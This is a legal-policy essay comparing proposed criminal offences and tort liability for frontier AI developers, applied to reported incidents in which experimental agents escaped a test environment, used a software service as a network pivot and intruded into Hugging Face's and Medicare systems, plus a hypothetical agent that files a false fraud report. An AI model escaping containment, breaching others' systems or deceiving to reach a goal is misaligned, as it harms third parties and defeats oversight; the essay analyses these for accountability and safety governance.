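On 10 November 2026 the Australian government published 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare breach. The eighth is that officials consider changing the criminal law to make AI safer. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes two options, criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a "failure to prevent" offence. The second would apply if a developer's model did something harmful and the developer had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. According to Bot Mutiny, officials may recommend either or both.

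The government accepted all the recommendations, but here it agreed only to consider an offence. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty. A Taiwanese news report from December, 葉's *澳洲擬祭刑責防範 AI 危害 未設防線恐涉犯罪* (2026), still describes the offence as a proposal. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the new laws would have covered it.

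Albanese, Ayres and Charlton had already promised national AI standards in a press release, *AI in Australia's interests*, and the government now plans to put mandatory safety duties into a bill in 2027. Frontier AI developers would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, report incidents rapidly, allow independent evaluation and publish safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce these duties. Criminal penalties for egregious non-compliance could apply even if nobody had yet come to harm, whereas the failure-to-prevent offence would apply only once a model had done something harmful.

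Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The failure-to-prevent wording would meet that aim, since a company could be guilty even if none of its staff knew what the agent was doing. It would cover development as well as sale. The agent in the Medicare breach was an experimental model that OpenAI used for internal training and evaluation, so an offence limited to commercial products would not have covered it.

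The published wording leaves unclear whether the company would have to prove that it took reasonable steps or the prosecution would have to prove that it did not. 葉 assumes the former, which is plausible because Australia's offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, in force since 2024, makes the company prove that it had adequate procedures. But the recommendation describes the failure to take reasonable steps as part of the offence, and under Australia's Criminal Code the prosecution normally has to prove every part. The Code also requires an omission to be intentional if the offence does not mention fault. Unless Parliament specified a different standard, a prosecutor might therefore have to prove that the company deliberately left out the precautions, which would defeat Burke's purpose.

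葉 also notes that under Britain's bribery offence a prosecutor must first prove that somebody committed bribery, whereas the Australian offence would require only harmful conduct by the model. This avoids the question of whether software can commit a crime, but it leaves "harmful conduct" undefined, and a company can hardly design reasonable precautions without knowing which harms count. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network would surely qualify. It is less clear whether a chatbot that gives bad medical advice would, or an agent that deletes its own user's files by mistake.

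### Doubts about using the criminal law

Michael Duffy, a law academic at Monash University, welcomed the plan but warned of "problems of proof" in establishing fault and in deciding whether a harm was foreseeable, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. A reverse burden would remove much of the difficulty in establishing fault, because the developer would have to produce its test results and logs. It would help less with foreseeability, because a court would still have to decide how specific a warning must be for a harm to count as foreseeable. After the 2026 incidents, every developer can foresee that an agent might leave its test environment, but it may not foresee how the agent would get out.

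Avinash Singh, a criminal lawyer, also questions whether criminal law suits behaviour that may be unpredictable. Taylor (2026), in *Humans or robots?*, quotes him as saying that no current offence covers harm that AI causes "without human intent or negligence", and that the failure-to-prevent offence would fill this gap. That overstates the effect of the recommended wording, because a company that took reasonable steps would not be guilty. The offence would cover unintended harm, but generally only if the company had been careless. The unpredictability of AI would help a developer's defence only if the developer had prepared for it, for example by limiting what its agents could access.

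Ed Santow, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, expects civil penalties to be "much more useful". He compares the plan to workplace safety law, where he says unreasonable conduct leads to a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can lead to criminal charges. His preference is reasonable, but the comparison is inexact because the model workplace law that most Australian states have adopted also makes ordinary breaches of safety duties criminal, without proof of a guilty mind. It reserves a heavier offence for recklessness and, in many states, gross negligence. Santow's arrangement would therefore be more lenient towards AI companies than Australian law is towards builders and factories.

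The government has not announced any penalties. According to The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026), Olivia Shen, an expert on national security and AI, suggested that a proposed duty of care for social media companies might be a benchmark. The maximum fine under that duty would be A$109.2 million. The EU AI Act's maximum for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of turnover, which exceeds A$109.2 million for any company with turnover above about A$3.6 billion. Large developers have far more turnover than that. Shen thinks a lower fine would seem too lenient but a much higher one might discourage investment, and that companies could leave a market of Australia's size more easily than Europe's.

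Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, instead argues that the people in charge should be criminally liable because the companies are so wealthy. He told the Guardian that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". The recommended offence covers only the company. Extending it to executives would strengthen deterrence, but it would also revive the objection to punishing individuals without proof of their own fault.

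The new offence could conflict with another recommendation, that the government explore protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses. These would be similar to existing rules that limit how agencies can use what companies tell them about cyberattacks. If prosecutors could use a promptly filed report as evidence, a developer's lawyers might advise it to write as little as possible. But a careless developer could shield itself by reporting first if the protection covered everything connected with the incident. Protecting the report but not the underlying logs would probably be the best compromise, although investigators could often use a well-written report to work out which logs to request.

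### Slabe's draft puts the burden on the developer

A more detailed proposal comes from Darryl Slabe, a former Australian policy adviser who led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, adapts Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud for use by the US Congress. The prosecution would have to prove two things:

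- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute;
- the defendant developed and deployed the system, whether it released the system publicly or used it internally.

The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

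Suppose the threshold is $1 million, and an agent that a company uses to compare suppliers' prices breaks into a hospital's booking system and does $5 million of damage. The prosecutor would use server logs and repair bills to prove the intrusion and the loss, and company records to prove that the company built and ran the agent. She would not need to prove that anyone expected the intrusion. The company might argue that it had tested the agent for this behaviour, restricted its internet access and watched it closely enough to stop it. If the evidence on those precautions was evenly balanced, the company would be convicted.

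Slabe calls this a negligence offence in substance, with the burden of proof reversed. He says it is not strict liability, a term he uses only for offences that allow no defence of care. Many lawyers use the term more broadly, for offences where the prosecutor does not have to prove knowledge or carelessness. His offence is strict in that sense, as is the sale of unsafe food in Britain.

He gives three reasons for preferring a new offence to Mihailis Diamantis's idea of treating a company's AI as its employee. First, if the company were automatically responsible for the AI's acts, the quality of its safeguards would not affect its guilt. Second, prosecutors would still have to prove a state of mind. Diamantis would infer it from patterns of harmful conduct, which could be difficult and expensive to establish. Third, under the new offence prosecutors would only have to prove harm, so they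 would not need to fit an agent's behaviour into a crime written for people. The third reason is the strongest, but it depends on a good definition of harm. Most of the 2026 intrusions did limited damage, so a high financial threshold would exclude them, while a low one could turn an ordinary software fault into a criminal case.

Other details of the offence would need work. The defence refers to harm that a system has "materially" assisted, such as a fraud planned with a chatbot, but the conduct element refers only to harm that the system caused. The words "developed and deployed" could also leave gaps when one organisation develops a system and another deploys it. If a hospital took a freely available model, removed its safeguards and connected it to patients' records, it would have deployed the model without developing it. The original developer, which had released the model publicly,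 might then be the only possible defendant, even though the hospital was better placed to prevent the harm.

### Why Slabe would protect careful developers

Slabe accepts that liability without any defence is a serious option, but rejects it for this offence. He argues that convicting a company that was ready to prove it had taken care would weaken the message of a conviction. He also cites the U.S. Supreme Court's presumption that serious crimes require fault, although Congress could override it with clear statutory language.

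His other reason is economic. He argues that activities subject to strict liability usually have a narrow benefit, so society loses little if the law deters some of them. Transporting nuclear waste, for instance, serves one purpose, while AI has many uses. This argument is less convincing, because food and drugs are among the most useful products and legislatures have applied strict liability to both for more than a century. Ramakrishnan's point that much of the benefit of AI goes to people other than the developer would support him better.

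Slabe makes an exception for some regulatory duties. He would hold a developer liable for missing an incident-reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit, regardless of anyone's state of mind. He doesn't specify whether these breaches should be crimes or lead to civil penalties. The exception is sensible either way, because a company can almost always find out when a report is due or whether an auditor has signed off. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create federal duties of this kind, including incident reports and independent audits.

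He expects few convictions under his main offence, since its purpose is to change how companies behave. At trial, a court would examine a developer's safeguards in public, and it might order a convicted company to withdraw a model or rebuild its compliance programme under supervision. With few trials, however, courts would rarely rule on which safeguards are adequate. Britain's bribery offence has had that problem because most large companies settled.

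### Two American bills that turn on recklessness

A bill from two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would still require proof that the company was at fault. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley announced plans for the bill on 29 September. It would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators had introduced the bill by the evening of 1 October, and describes the liability as both criminal and civil.

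The bill's effect on the law depends on how those two parts fit together. A person who tells an agent to hack a bank already intends the intrusion, so confirming that hacking law applies to him adds little. The bill would matter much more if reckless design could replace the intention that the law now requires. A prosecutor could then argue that a developer knew its agents were escaping from their test environments and carried on without good reason. Hawley said that if a company recklessly makes a product that crashes a hospital's emergency room, "the people who made it" should be responsible.

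As introduced by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal in October 2025, the GUARD Act would make it a crime to design, develop or offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it poses a risk of drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct. A second offence, with the same fault requirement, would cover chatbots that encourage suicide, self-injury or imminent violence. Each offence would carry a maximum fine of $100,000. The bill would also ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and require age checks, with civil penalties for breaches.

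A developer that was unaware of the danger would not be guilty under either bill, which answers most of the moral objections to strict liability. But both bills give developers a reason to stay ignorant. A company that never tested whether its chatbot encourages self-harm may not have disregarded any known risk, and wilful blindness counts as knowledge only if the company already suspected the danger. A due-diligence defence creates a better incentive, because a company that has not looked for obvious dangers can hardly prove it was diligent.

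### Florida would treat a chatbot as an accomplice

On 8 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed applying the state's accomplice law to AI companies. Under that law, a person who aids or encourages a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. Nair (2026) reports in *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes* that the proposal would judge AI systems by their words and actions, and hold companies responsible if they had practical control over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. It would also make companies criminally and civilly liable for failing to deal with known loopholes.

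Uthmeier had already opened a criminal investigation into the role of AI in a shooting at Florida State University and sued OpenAI and its chief executive over alleged deceptive practices. A convicted company could face fines, restitution to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of its business. His office was still working on the proposal with Florida legislators when Nair wrote about it.

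The comparison with a human accomplice leaves out the accomplice's intention. If a man asks a shop assistant which knife is sharpest and later stabs someone, the assistant is not guilty unless she meant to help with a crime. A chatbot answering the same question would use the same words. If Florida considered only the words, the chatbot's company could be guilty of helping with a murder that nobody at the company could have foreseen. This would be far harsher than a conviction for a food offence, because the company would be convicted of the murder itself.

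Florida could avoid this by asking what a human who said the same things, with the same information, would have intended. Helping with a stabbing after the user had announced his plan would then count against the chatbot's developer, but answering an ordinary question about knives would not. But this would test the chatbot's apparent intention rather than the company's care, so a developer could still be guilty because its safeguards failed once in a billion conversations. The rule on known loopholes is easier to defend, as long as prosecutors have to prove that the company knew of the loophole and had a reasonable chance to close it.

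### Earlier models from Singapore and Britain

In 2021 a law reform committee of the Singapore Academy of Law, a professional body, reported on criminal liability for robots and AI. The committee saw little difficulty with cases where a person deliberately used a system to commit a crime. Accidental harm was harder, because many people contribute to a system and it may be impossible to say whose carelessness caused the accident. One option in the report was to copy workplace safety law. A statute would require particular organisations to take reasonably practicable measures to avoid harm, and failing to do so would be an offence.

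A duty of this kind has an advantage over the failure-to-prevent offences because prosecutors do not have to wait for an accident. An inspector who found a developer running dangerous tests on a computer with an open internet connection could act immediately. However, developers would be less certain about what the law required, particularly in the early years, unless the regulator also published guidance.

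Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a narrower approach to self-driving cars. A company must accept responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally not guilty of a driving offence, and neither is the company. The regulator can instead require the company to fix the problem, fine it or suspend its authorisation. The company does commit an offence if it withholds safety-relevant information from the regulator, or gives false or misleading safety-relevant information, unless it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The maximum penalty is higher if the offence is connected with a death or serious injury.

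The law reformers behind the 2024 Act wanted companies to report faults and learn from accidents, and thought that prosecuting them for each driving error would discourage this. The same division could suit AI agents, with a developer facing civil measures if its agent broke into a server, and prosecution if the developer hid the intrusion or misreported its tests. This would have mattered in the Medicare breach, where OpenAI waited four weeks after recording the incident before telling the Australian government. But the British scheme works only because a car cannot legally drive itself on public roads without authorisation, so the regulator already knows which company to ask. Few countries have a similar requirement for AI models.

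### An offence without a defence

Pollution law offers a model for a much stricter offence. In Alphacell v Woodward, leaves and brambles blocked the pumps that kept a paper company's dirty water out of a river, and the water overflowed. The company's directors thought they had done everything possible to prevent this, but the House of Lords held that the company had caused the pollution simply by operating the plant.

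The House of Lords went further in the 1998 Empress Car case. A company kept diesel in a tank whose tap had no lock. An unknown person opened the tap, and the diesel ran into a river. The judges upheld the company's conviction because vandalism was an ordinary risk of storing diesel in that way. Only an extraordinary event would have broken the link between the company's conduct and the pollution.

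A similar AI offence might prohibit a company from causing an AI system to enter another person's computer without permission. The company would then have no excuse if an agent found a new way out of its test environment, and perhaps none if a customer misused the agent, provided such misuse was common. The argument for this is that the developer created the hazard, profits from it and controls how well it is contained, while the owner of a distant server can do much less. Prosecutors would also have no reason to study the developer's paperwork until sentencing.

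The analogy is limited because a company can usually keep diesel out of a river by building a good enough wall, while nobody yet knows how to build an equally reliable barrier around a capable agent that must use the internet to be useful. An absolute offence would therefore be easiest to justify for tests that a developer could run with no outside connection. If it also covered agents that customers send onto the open internet, courts would convict some developers that had used the best methods available.

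### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who is liable | Conduct element | Fault the prosecution must prove | Defence and who proves it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: failure to prevent | The company responsible for developing the model | Harmful conduct by the model, without reasonable steps to prevent it | Undecided | Reasonable steps matter, but the burden is undecided | Undecided |
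| Australia: regulatory breaches | Probably companies covered by the planned AI standards | "Egregious" non-compliance | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Slabe: main offence | A company that developed and deployed the system | Harm above a threshold | None | Reasonable precautions and due diligence, for the company to prove | No figure; courts could also order reforms |
| Slabe: missed reports and audits | The developer | Missing a deadline, or releasing a model without a required audit | None | None described | Not specified; may be civil |
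| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and users | Reckless design or deployment; hacking through an agent | Recklessness for design and deployment; less clear for hacking | No reverse burden described | Includes the existing penalties for hacking |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | Anyone who designs, develops or offers the chatbot | A chatbot that endangers minors sexually, or encourages suicide or violence | Knowledge or reckless disregard | None needed, since the prosecution must prove fault | Fine of up to $100,000 per offence |
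| Florida proposal | Companies with practical control of the system | AI that takes part in a crime; leaving a known loophole open | Unclear for the first; knowledge of the loophole for the second | None described | Fines, restitution, a monitor, suspension of business |
| Singapore's 2021 option | Organisations named in the statute | Failing to take measures against harm | None, if it followed British workplace law | Reasonable practicability, which the accused proves in Britain | Left open |
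| UK Automated Vehicles Act: safety information | Companies authorised or licensed to run self-driving vehicles | False, misleading or withheld safety information | None | Reasonable precautions and due diligence, for the company to prove | A fine, or prison for individuals; higher after a death or serious injury |

Only the liability for missed reports and audits clearly requires no fault, and it may not be criminal. Florida's accomplice rule might not require fault either, depending on its final wording. Under Slabe's main offence and the British vehicle offence, the prosecutor does not have to prove fault, but a careful company can still avoid conviction. The two Senate bills mostly require fault, and Australia has not yet decided.

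### Making developers pay instead

The main alternative to a new crime is strict liability in tort. American courts already apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the usual modern test, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Gabriel Weil argues that frontier AI development belongs in this class. According to Slabe, Weil compares it to keeping wild animals, where the owner of a tiger is liable for the injuries it causes even if its cage was strong.

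To defend his argument now that chatbots are in very common use, Weil would have to say that hardly anyone trains a frontier model, just as many people benefit from demolition but few handle the dynamite. The requirement of physical harm is a bigger obstacle for the 2026 intrusions, which mostly involved copied data and repair costs. A legislature could remove both obstacles by writing the rule into a statute.

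Weil proposes punitive damages to address disasters that no company could pay for. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $20 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million, but the developer will largely ignore it because it would go bankrupt long before paying the full damages. If the smaller accident happens, the court could add $1 billion in punitive damages. At a 1 in 10 chance, that is an expected cost of $100 million, which would give the developer a reason to spend money on preventing the catastrophe.

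The award depends heavily on the court's estimate of the risk. If the true chance of catastrophe was 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $100 million, and the developer would have paid ten times too much. Experts' estimates of such risks differ by more than a factor of ten. It would also be unusual for a court to punish a company on the basis of a harm that nobody suffered.

Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm also favours strict liability for AI developers, though he seems to mean civil liability. At Hawley's hearing on 30 September, he told senators that criminal law has a place, but that the need to prove intent can limit hacking laws written for human offenders. Roll Call reports that he praised the common law as "flexible and adaptable" and pointed to state tort law and federal consumer protection law as existing ways to hold developers to account.

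Tort avoids the injustice of convicting a careful company, and it pays damages to the victim rather than a fine to the state. Slabe is sympathetic to Weil's argument but thinks damages are not enough, because they move money between two parties without marking the conduct as wrong. He adds that a court can make a convicted company change its practices or withdraw a model. Courts can also issue orders in civil cases, and regulators can have similar powers, so condemnation is the more distinctive benefit of a conviction. A public prosecutor could also have acted even though Hugging Face decided not to sue.

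## How well would the factory and food model fit frontier AI?

Factory and food offences work best when a company can tell whether it is complying and an inspector can check. An inspector can see whether an overhead shaft is covered, and a chemist can measure the water in milk. Frontier AI developers resemble factory owners and food sellers in several relevant ways, but nobody has found an equally simple way to check that an AI agent is safe.

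| | Factories and food | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk? | Usually the occupier or seller, or its supplier | The developer knows most, but sometimes nobody knows |
| Is safe practice settled? | Largely, after decades of accidents | Some agreement on procedures, little on results |
| Can an inspector measure a breach? | Often, by looking or by a laboratory test | A missing test or late report, yes; an unsafe model, rarely |
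| How many firms are there, and how often do courts hear cases? | Many thousands of firms, with prosecutions every year | A handful of firms, and almost no rulings on what care requires |
| How does anyone trace the harm? | Usually to one machine or one supplier | Through logs that the developer mostly holds |
| Can the firm pay for the worst harm? | Often, though one disaster can ruin a small firm | Not for a catastrophe |

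### The developer has the evidence

In R v Chargot, nobody could say why the dumper truck had overturned, but OpenAI traced its incident back two months, to a note that one agent left on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file. An outsider would have had far less evidence. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents had attacked it, as Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, and it was OpenAI that identified the agents as its own.

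Frontier companies hold much of the technical expertise, as Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify*, which strengthens the argument from *Sault Ste. Marie* for making the accused prove that it took care. Critics who think AI is too complicated for a criminal court are partly right, because prosecutors would struggle to prove from outside the company that a test was careless. But the complexity is much less of an obstacle for a rich company that built the system and employs the experts.

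*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) goes further and proposes that a developer that keeps its practices closed should have to show that its model did not cause a reported harm. This seems excessive in a criminal case, because almost any victim of a cyberattack could report it and leave several companies to prove that they were not involved. A duty to keep logs and let a regulator search them would solve most of the problem created by closed practices, and the prosecutor could still be required to prove that the model caused the harm.

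There are also few developers to watch. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American frontier firms at five to ten, far fewer than the mills that the first British factory inspectors had to cover. The disadvantage is that courts would rarely rule on what reasonable care requires, as with Britain's bribery offence. The regulator would have to explain more of this itself, by publishing guidance and reasons for its decisions.

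### What would count as a fence?

Governments are starting to agree that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. This agreement is about procedure, and two developers who follow the same procedure could release models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Ball and Ramakrishnan call the nature of dangerous properties "murky and contested". For example, researchers disagree about whether a model that deceives its developer in an experiment would also do so in ordinary use.

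Lawmakers can choose something measurable as a substitute, but it may soon be out of date because frontier AI changes faster than a product like milk. California's SB 1047 relied on the amount of computation used to train a model. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI introduced models that spend longer reasoning before they answer. One of them, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

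Some AI precautions are nevertheless easy to inspect. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit systems of the kind used in nuclear plants, told Booth that OpenAI's test environment was not truly sealed, because the agents could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often keep such systems off the internet altogether. An inspector can check for a network connection much as he would check for a missing guard. A rule against network connections would therefore suit tests of a model's ability to attack computers, but not an agent that books travel, which needs a connection just as the grinding wheel in John Summers v Frost needed a gap in its hood.

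### Three possible offences

The draft provisions below make these approaches easier to compare. Each applies only to companies and carries a fine. "Serious harm" means death, serious injury, a loss of more than $1 million or the theft of another organisation's confidential data.

- **A, the absolute offence.** A company is guilty if an AI system that it developed or deployed causes serious harm to somebody outside the company. There is no defence.
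- **B, the due-diligence offence.** The same, except that the company is not guilty if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent the harm.
- **C, the specific-breach offence.** A frontier AI developer is guilty, without proof of fault, if it deploys a model without a required evaluation, tests a model's ability to attack computers without cutting off the internet and monitoring the test as it runs, or fails to report a serious incident within 72 hours of any employee recognising it.

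The duty to evaluate would have some precedent. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), California already requires developers' published frameworks to cover the review of risk assessments before release or "extensive" internal use. The reporting deadline has to start when somebody recognises the incident, because a company cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. Once the deadline is running, the reason for a late report would not matter.

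### The drafts applied to Hugging Face

Under the absolute offence, a prosecutor would need to prove only that OpenAI's agents took Hugging Face's data, which OpenAI has admitted. The company would have no defence and could only offer mitigation at sentencing. Had this offence existed in 2025, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to run such tests on disconnected machines, or run fewer of them. It would have had little reason to prepare documents for trial, because they could not have helped it win.

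Whether OpenAI had committed the due-diligence offence would be open to argument. The company could again say that it had fixed every weakness it knew of, and add that it had told the maker of the affected software about the earlier flaw within days. But its technical report would weaken this defence. When on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, responders had already found agents using the software service as a "network pivot", a stepping stone to other systems. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also concludes that the safeguards it uses on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not monitor models under evaluation by default.

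A company that has a working precaution but doesn't use it in its most dangerous tests will struggle to prove diligence, so I think a court would probably convict. To avoid conviction, a developer would extend its monitoring to tests and give on-call staff clear authority to stop them. It might also produce a signed risk assessment stating that the agents had no direct internet access, which would have been accurate but wouldn't have made the tests safer.

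The specific-breach offence gives a mixed result. The intrusion happened during an evaluation, and a law requiring tests of hacking ability could have obliged OpenAI to run much the same one. The prosecution would therefore rely on the rule about test conditions rather than a duty to evaluate, using network settings and monitoring records as evidence. OpenAI would have little defence, and an inspector could have found the breach before the agents reached anyone else's computer. However, companies would probably comply on paper by naming one employee as the monitor of hundreds of agents. Few legislators would have thought of this rule in 2025, though it is easy to write now.

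OpenAI would probably not have breached the reporting rule in the Hugging Face case if it had told the regulator as quickly as it told the victim. The four-week delay in the Medicare case would have breached the rule.

The definition of a reportable incident matters a great deal. In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposed definition covers conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and expose that party's confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the compromise of OpenAI's own software service in June, which was the best warning anyone had. The duty should therefore cover escapes from a test environment even if the agents reach only the developer's own systems.

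### A customer who misuses a released model

Suppose a criminal disguises his plan as a series of ordinary programming questions and uses a model's answers to steal a clinic's patient records. Under the absolute offence, the prosecutor would have to prove the theft and the model's part in it. The developer would argue that the criminal caused the harm, but this argument might fail for the same reason as in the Empress Car case.

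*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that the law should distinguish a model's misuse from its escape. More than a year before the Hugging Face intrusion, Ball wrote that few people would dispute OpenAI's civil liability if one of its models got out of a test and defrauded strangers. But he compares misuse to telephone fraud, where victims can't sue the telephone company, because he thinks AI will be a similarly basic technology with too many uses for its developers to answer for all of them.

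The comparison is weaker when a developer runs the model on its own computers, because it can see a customer's requests and refuse them. Ball himself includes monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards frontier AI developers should provide. The due-diligence offence fits this case best, since it would make the developer answer for what it could reasonably have noticed. The developer could defend itself with evidence of its filters, its identity checks for customers who want hacking tools and its response to earlier reports of misuse. It would therefore have a reason to improve all of these. It would also have a reason to make customers tick a box promising not to commit crimes. The absolute offence would probably lead it to refuse many more requests, including those from people who defend computer networks.

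A developer that had run the required evaluation and reported the theft would not be guilty of the specific-breach offence. Food law is similar, in that a dairy is liable for the state of its milk at the time of sale, not for what the buyer does with it. The closest AI equivalent would be an offence of releasing a model that fails a set test of resistance to misuse. Developers would train their models to pass that test, so the regulator would have to keep the questions secret and change them often.

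### A careful developer surprised by a new behaviour

Suppose an AI agent that chases unpaid invoices works out that a bank will freeze an account after a fraud report. It files a false report against a small manufacturer that owes money, and the manufacturer loses $2 million before the bank corrects the mistake. The developer had commissioned outside tests, limited the agent's access and monitored it closely, and nobody had seen an agent do this before.

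Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, expects such cases to be rare, because one can usually trace harm to a failure of design, testing or supervision. In *Corporate Accountability for AI* he prefers organisation-wide standards of care to strict liability. He may be right about AI in general, but new behaviour is more likely in frontier AI than in a dairy.

A prosecutor could prove the absolute offence from the agent's log and the bank's records, and the developer would have no defence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) also compares such an offence to pollution law. It suggests that strict liability would make developers more proactive, but acknowledges the objection that they are already trying. People can still trick models into ignoring their safeguards, despite more than twenty years of research on such attacks. If more effort would not have prevented the harm,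 the threat of conviction can only affect whether, when and how widely the developer deploys the agent. For example, the developer might start with fewer customers or stop the agent from dealing with banks.

The due-diligence defence should succeed here but, as Kajunju points out about escaping agents, only the first developer to face a given misbehaviour can plausibly claim to be surprised. Companies might respond by listing every misbehaviour they can think of, but a list without precautions could help the prosecutor. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that a company's own risk analyses can be evidence that it foresaw a harm.

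Under the specific-breach offence, this developer is not liable if it reports in time. It also has no new reason to look for such behaviour until the regulator adds that behaviour to the required evaluation.

### Deployers, open weights and foreign developers

Many companies may handle a model between its training and the harm it causes. The 1974 Act already divides duties between employers and the suppliers of their equipment. Similarly, a developer could be responsible for testing a model, and the company that deploys it could be responsible for the accounts, passwords and money it gives the model. A small deployer could rely on the developer's test results, as a corner shop can rely on its supplier's checks, but it should lose that protection if it removes the model's safeguards.

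The factory and food model is harder to apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Their developers usually cannot monitor how people use them, and Ball notes that a user can often strip out the safeguards with very little computing power. Developers also cannot recall a file from thousands of private computers the way a dairy can recall bad milk. Under the absolute offence, a developer would remain liable for years for whatever strangers did with its model, so it would probably stop publishing weights. That would also end legitimate research and cheap local uses. The due-diligence and specific-breach offences would focus on the period just before release, when the developer still has control. The required evaluation should therefore include tests of the model with its safeguards removed.

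The courts can reach a foreign developer that has local customers and offices, as they can under the Bribery Act. A developer that only posts its weights online may have no local assets to seize or staff to summon. Under food law, a seller who imports food has more to prove than one who resells a local product. Similarly, a domestic company that offers a foreign model to customers could take on the duty to evaluate it. This would not affect criminals who download the model themselves.

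### Will companies look for faults?

The Coors brewery in Colorado paid for a review of its operations and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol vapour. The state sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known without the review. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) use this example in *Environmental Self-Auditing* to introduce a model much like Arlen's, except that the company looks for faults in its operations rather than guilty employees.

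Suppose there is an even chance that an AI model has a hidden fault that would cause $100 million of harm. Looking for the fault costs $5 million, and fixing it costs another $60 million. The developer should look, because looking and then fixing any fault costs $35 million on average, while doing nothing causes $50 million of expected harm.

Prosecutors discover half of the faults that appear in a company's files, but only a quarter of the rest. A fine of $200 million, the harm divided by the one-in-two chance of discovery, gives a developer that has found the fault enough reason to fix it. But a developer that never looks expects to pay only

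½ × ¼ × $200 million = $25 million

This is less than $35 million, so the developer doesn't look. A defence for companies that fixed every fault worth fixing would not change the result, because a developer that never looked would still expect to pay only $25 million. Pfaff and Sanchirico, like Arlen and Kraakman, would raise the fine for companies that did not investigate. If that fine were $400 million, a developer that didn't look would expect to pay $50 million, so it would look.

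The specific-breach offence is another solution, because it punishes a missing evaluation even if the model turns out to have no fault. In this example, a fine above $10 million is enough if inspectors always notice that an evaluation is missing. On its own, the offence would let the developer find a fault and leave it unfixed, so the law would also need a duty to fix what the evaluation reveals or a penalty for the harm. The regulator would also have to specify the evaluation well enough that a company could not comply by running a test designed to find nothing.

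### Will they report what they find?

Under the absolute offence, Anthropic's search of its old test runs would have supplied the evidence for three convictions, so a cautious lawyer would have advised against the search. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports a similar problem in cyber insurance, where companies bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that companies would have strong reasons to suppress information about risk unless the law protected them.

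A duty to report can also discourage testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show that firms gather more information about their products if they are allowed to keep bad results to themselves. In their model, the difference disappears if firms are strictly liable for the harm, because they are then indifferent about revealing what they know. This result probably does not extend to the absolute offence, because a fine depends on prosecutors finding out about the offence, and they can do so from the firm's disclosure. A duty to report incidents therefore needs to be paired with a duty to test.

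Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had a policy of rewarding companies that report their own violations. It can waive the punitive part of a fine if the company found the violation through a regular audit, reported it promptly and corrected it within 60 days. The company still pays back what it gained by breaking the rule. The agency advertised the policy's popularity, but *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) found that failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations, compared with 17.0% in ordinary enforcement. Of the 600 violations in an EPA newsletter, 511 were apparently GTE's failures to tell local authorities about batteries.

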